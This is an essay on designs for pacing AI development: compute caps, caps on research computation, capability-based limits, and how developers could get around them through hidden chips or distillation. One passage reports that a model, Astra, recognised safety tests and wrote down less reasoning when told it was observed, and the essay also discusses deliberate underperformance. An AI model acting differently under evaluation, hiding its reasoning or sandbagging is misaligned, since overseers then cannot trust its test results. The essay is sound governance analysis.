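The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text after pretraining, which leaves out gains from reinforcement learning and other later stages. An average rate also doesn't show sudden gains. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, roughly as much as two years of ordinary progress. And some improvements greatly reduce the computation needed for very large runs but reduce it little for small ones, so an estimate based on the largest runs may exaggerate what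 developers could do under a low cap.

A cap might also slow the improvement in methods, because researchers test new ideas by running experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of AI's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete. A horizon that doubled every four months would then double every eight. But the model excludes the case that supporters of a cap worry about most, in which AIs speed up software research without needing more chips.

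### A cap that lasts ten years

Someone who relies on a fixed cap for $T$ years has to set it at

$$C = \frac{L}{g^{T}}$$

where $L$ is the size of run that would be dangerous with today's methods. Nobody knows $L$. If it were 10^28 FLOP, a cap meant to last ten years would have to start at about 1.7 × 10^23 with $g$ at 3, and at 1.7 × 10^20 with $g$ at 6. Sixteen H100s at full speed would finish a run of that second size in under three hours.

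At the higher rate, a fixed cap alone therefore can't work for the ten years that Plan A requires. Regulators could lower it every year, but they would soon have to police runs small enough for a university's computers. A cap can still work for a few years. If $L$ is 10^28, a cap of 10^26 becomes unsafe after 4.2 years if $g$ is 3, and after 2.6 years if $g$ is 6.

### Ways around a cap

Developers can also get more capability without a larger run, for example by adding computation after pretraining. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that people disagree about whether a threshold should count this added computation. The physicist Anthony Aguirre counts it in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), and his total for a fine-tuned model includes the original training. The MIRI draft has a separate limit for existing models because many of them are freely available for download. Governments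 can't stop people from using those models, but they can stop large modifications.

A developer can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or running more copies of it. Aguirre would limit the speed at which anyone may run an AI to 10^20 operations a second, equal to about 100,000 H100s. The MIRI draft restricts large clusters to monitored sites but puts no such limit on the use of existing models. Scher and colleagues accept that a cap on training would no longer be enough if people could already cause a catastrophe by using an existing model. The cap therefore has to be in place before anyone builds such a model.

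Splitting a forbidden run into small pieces is harder. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take two years on 16 H100s, even at full speed. Someone might link many such clusters, so the draft counts chips as a single cluster if they share a fast connection or work on the same task. But a cap on single runs doesn't limit how many runs a company can do, so it can still do a great deal of research within the law. Ten thousand experiments of 10^22 FLOP each add up to 10^26 FLOP.

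Copying from stronger models is even cheaper. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on the output of a better one. Aguirre would count the better model's training towards the copy's total, but a foreign company that copies without permission is unlikely to declare it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't draw on American work. Distillation is only part of that advantage, which also comes from published methods, leaks and espionage.

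### Finding the chips

The last way around a cap is to use chips that inspectors don't know about. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. Astral Codex Ten explains that most chips are in data centres that are hard to hide, because they are the size of small cities and use as much electricity as a power plant can supply. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia, which designs the chips, and TSMC, which makes them. New chips are easier to control because only a few factories can produce them.

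The other 1.5% could still be a lot of chips. Suppose a country has the equivalent of 10 million H100s and hides 150,000. Running at half of full speed, those chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 16 days, so a government that hid them could break any of the caps discussed here. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total.

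The AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, assuming it has only the missing 1.5%. The hidden project would have to invent better methods and build several generations of models with a small fraction of the computing power that companies use openly.

That estimate depends heavily on the share of chips that investigators find. Suppose that research goes six times slower with a tenth of the computing power, and that a project with 1.5% of the chips would need 12 years. If investigators found only 95% of the chips and the project had the rest, it would need less than 5 years. Smugglers' customers don't appear in Nvidia's records, so an error of this size is plausible. A treaty that needs ten years should therefore include a test of the search. For example, each government could secretly set aside some chips, with a neutral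 referee watching, and see how many the other side's investigators find.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. The MIRI draft gives countries only 120 days to move their larger clusters to declared sites, so it would rely at first on inspectors with continuous physical access. Countries would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

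Inspections can expose a secret breach, but a government that expels the inspectors still has its data centres and might need only months to train a forbidden model. In that case, the draft relies on sanctions and, as a last resort, on other countries disrupting the project. Scher and colleagues concede that destroying the chips and the means of making them would leave much more time to react, perhaps a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI.

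### The search for new algorithms

Critics of Plan A object that limits on large clusters still let people use small ones to search for an algorithm that could train a dangerous AI on modest hardware. Plan A replies that open publication weakens the incentive to search. This reply is incomplete, because Google published the transformer voluntarily and its researchers had still looked for it.

A better argument for the plan is that most algorithmic progress, about 90% by one estimate, depends on large experiments. If that estimate is right and the rules stop all such experiments, only a tenth of the usual progress continues. With $g$ at 3, methods would then become 3 times as efficient over ten years, and a cap with a modest margin would hold. If only half of progress depends on large experiments, methods would become 243 times as efficient. If research doesn't slow at all, they would become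 about 59,000 times as efficient.

Scher and colleagues don't want to rely on the 90%, so their treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, although they admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They worry about steady progress, sudden jumps, and the possibility that someone finds an entirely different approach to AI that needs few chips. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could check on them through interviews and protected whistleblowers. Runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods from an approved list, and an unfamiliar method would be a sign of illegal research.

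A ban on research is much harder to verify than a limit on data centres. A researcher can work out an idea on paper, and one success by someone the authorities overlooked could be enough to defeat the ban. The ban would still slow progress, since researchers who can't publish, hire or raise money will discover less. Whether it is necessary depends mostly on how much progress needs large experiments. Developers could investigate that now by testing how many of the past decade's discoveries researchers could have made with small experiments.

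### Caps on research computation

Governments could limit the total computing power that a company spends on improving its AI, instead of limiting each run. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose this on behalf of the AI Futures Project in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would disclose how they use their computers, independent auditors would check the disclosures, and the companies would then shift computing power from capabilities research to other uses. This is their illustration of such a shift.

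| Use of the company's computers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research on capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Programs that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The cap covers experiments as well as the final training run, so developers can't avoid it by splitting their work into smaller runs. It also costs them less than a pause, since they can earn money with the computers they no longer use for research.

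Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the rapid phase of AI improving AI by about a year. They think this is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up a longer-lasting arrangement, such as Plan A or a halt.

A percentage cap on capabilities research gains only limited time if a company's total computing power keeps growing. Suppose a company cuts the share it spends on this research from 64% to 15%, and triples its total computing power every year. After about 16 months, 15% of the new total equals 64% of the old one. From then on, the company has more computing power for capabilities research than it had before the cap, although still less than it would have had otherwise. To stop the growth, regulators would need a fixed ceiling or a percentage that falls each year.

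Companies could also try to get around the cap by paying another firm to generate training data, or by learning from their customers' conversations with the model. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested forbidding both. It also expected companies to pass off capabilities research as safety research, and safety research often improves capabilities anyway. It would therefore require companies to publish the results of work done under the safety allowance, so that any company that cheated would be paying for research its rivals could use for free.

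Even rules that don't mention computing power need audits of this kind. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that a company can break almost any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored computers. If an audit covers 90% of a company's computers, the other 10% are more than enough to hide a project.

Whether America could adopt such a cap alone depends on its lead. The AI Futures Project estimated that if American companies stopped completely, Chinese ones would need about a year to catch up, while Scher and colleagues put it at around six months. ChinaTalk concludes that with limits on computing power, America would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. One reason is that each further step in capability requires several times more computing power than the last, so a company that gives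 up a large share of its computers falls only a little behind. But this also makes the cap less effective, because it hardly slows the company down.

Capabilities could also jump when the cap ends, as they could after a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that this happens only if people suddenly lift or evade the restriction and can then catch up to where they would have been. A cap on research computation is easy to lift or evade suddenly, since computers that serve customers could go back to research the same day. Catching up is less certain, because the company would still have missed a year or more of experiments.

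### Limits tied to measured capability

Both kinds of cap use computing power as a stand-in for danger. The alternative is to measure what models can do and stop developers at a set level of capability. Amodei's capability thresholds, which models may pass only with matching improvements in safety and security, are a limit of this kind. He lists pacing the frontier as the fifth principle he wants in American law. In November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also proposed "evolving limits" tied to capability, though OpenAI concedes that measuring capability is still a problem.

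If the measurements were reliable, this would be the best of the three designs. Better algorithms couldn't weaken the limit, because training would have to stop when a model reached it, however little computation the training had used. Developers of harmless models could use as many chips as they liked.

The measurements aren't reliable yet. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* describes safety tests of OpenAI's model Astra. About half the time, Astra could tell that it was being tested, and when told that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it in September. Ignoring the tests that Astra recognised wouldn't solve the problem, because the tests with the highest stakes may be the easiest to recognise. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*,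 Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, argues that nobody can measure the frontier at all.

A model's capabilities are easier to measure than its intentions. If a model hides an ability, training it further on the relevant task will usually reveal it, and the AI Futures Project thinks this would probably expose deliberate underperformance. No comparable method can show that a model has good intentions. Enforcing a plain ceiling on capability requires measuring only capabilities. Amodei's rule requires measuring both, because it lets a company pass the ceiling once it has improved safety enough.

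Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a version of pacing in which a company has to present a *safety case*, an argument that its model won't cause harm or escape control. If outside auditors aren't convinced, the company has to halt development until it has dealt with their concerns. Westover objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on contested judgements while companies pressed them to approve, and companies would probably carry on as before with official approval.

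He also thinks such a rule would take effect too late, because it lets companies go at full speed until they are close to the danger, when they may be unable to slow down quickly enough. A rule about releasing models also doesn't cover everything a company does. Thieves could steal its research methods and build a dangerous model elsewhere, even if the company never built one.

In August the AI Futures Project had called limits based on assessed risk its best guess at the ideal system, but warned that they would need more preparation. One of its reasons for favoring them still holds. A constant cap on research computation would delay companies mostly while AIs are relatively weak, whereas a limit based on risk would slow them down later, when each extra month is more valuable because the AIs can help with safety research. The two positions are compatible if auditors can't yet run a risk-based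 system but could learn to.

The August proposal also shows that a limit's adequacy depends on the number chosen. Its example limit allowed each company an average risk of about 1% a month, which adds up to roughly 40% over 17 months for three companies. The group chose this figure because it thought America could do no better alone without falling behind China, but called it enormously high. Every company could obey the rule and the total risk would still be far above HSE's upper limit of about 1% over a century.

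IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a narrower trigger. Regulators would identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computers to safety research or to new uses of existing AI. The plan would impose little burden if AI never automates much research, but the thresholds and incentives would have to be ready before any company crossed a threshold.

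### When each design would suffice

| Design | Conditions for reaching the target |
|---|---|
| Cap on single runs | No dangerous model exists yet. The cap starts far below the dangerous size. Regulators lower it as fast as methods improve, or research slows sharply. Inspectors find nearly all chips in every country that could build such a model. |
| Cap on research computation | Auditors can see almost all of a company's computers. The cap is a fixed amount or a falling share. Every company close to the frontier is covered. The time gained is long enough for the remaining safety work. |
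| Limit on measured capability | Tests reveal what a model can do even if it tries to hide it. The limit leaves room for errors and for the time it takes to stop. Auditors can refuse permission and make the refusal stick. All leading developers are covered. |

As of early December 2026, no proposal in force meets the conditions in any row. The European and American thresholds may do some good by informing regulators, but they do not contribute to a cap because they do not forbid anything.

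Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments carried it out today. That is plausible on their model of the danger, because the treaty combines a low cap with limits on research and a search for existing chips. They add that governments lack the political will, and that further progress could make the treaty too weak. If $g$ is 3, each year of negotiation removes two-thirds of the cap's remaining margin.

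The 15% cap on research computation would provide too little time under its designers' own model, which requires many years. Under Amodei's model, it would provide one of the one or two years he asked for. Lifland prefers the cap to Amodei's capability thresholds because auditors can count chips today, but nobody can yet verify that a highly capable AI system is safe.

Governments can combine designs. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the computing power that companies use for research, a tax on research computing below the cap, and a cap on single training runs as a backstop. The backstop would help if a company hid its experiments but couldn't hide one enormous run. It wouldn't help against hidden chips, because all three measures rely on knowing where the chips are.
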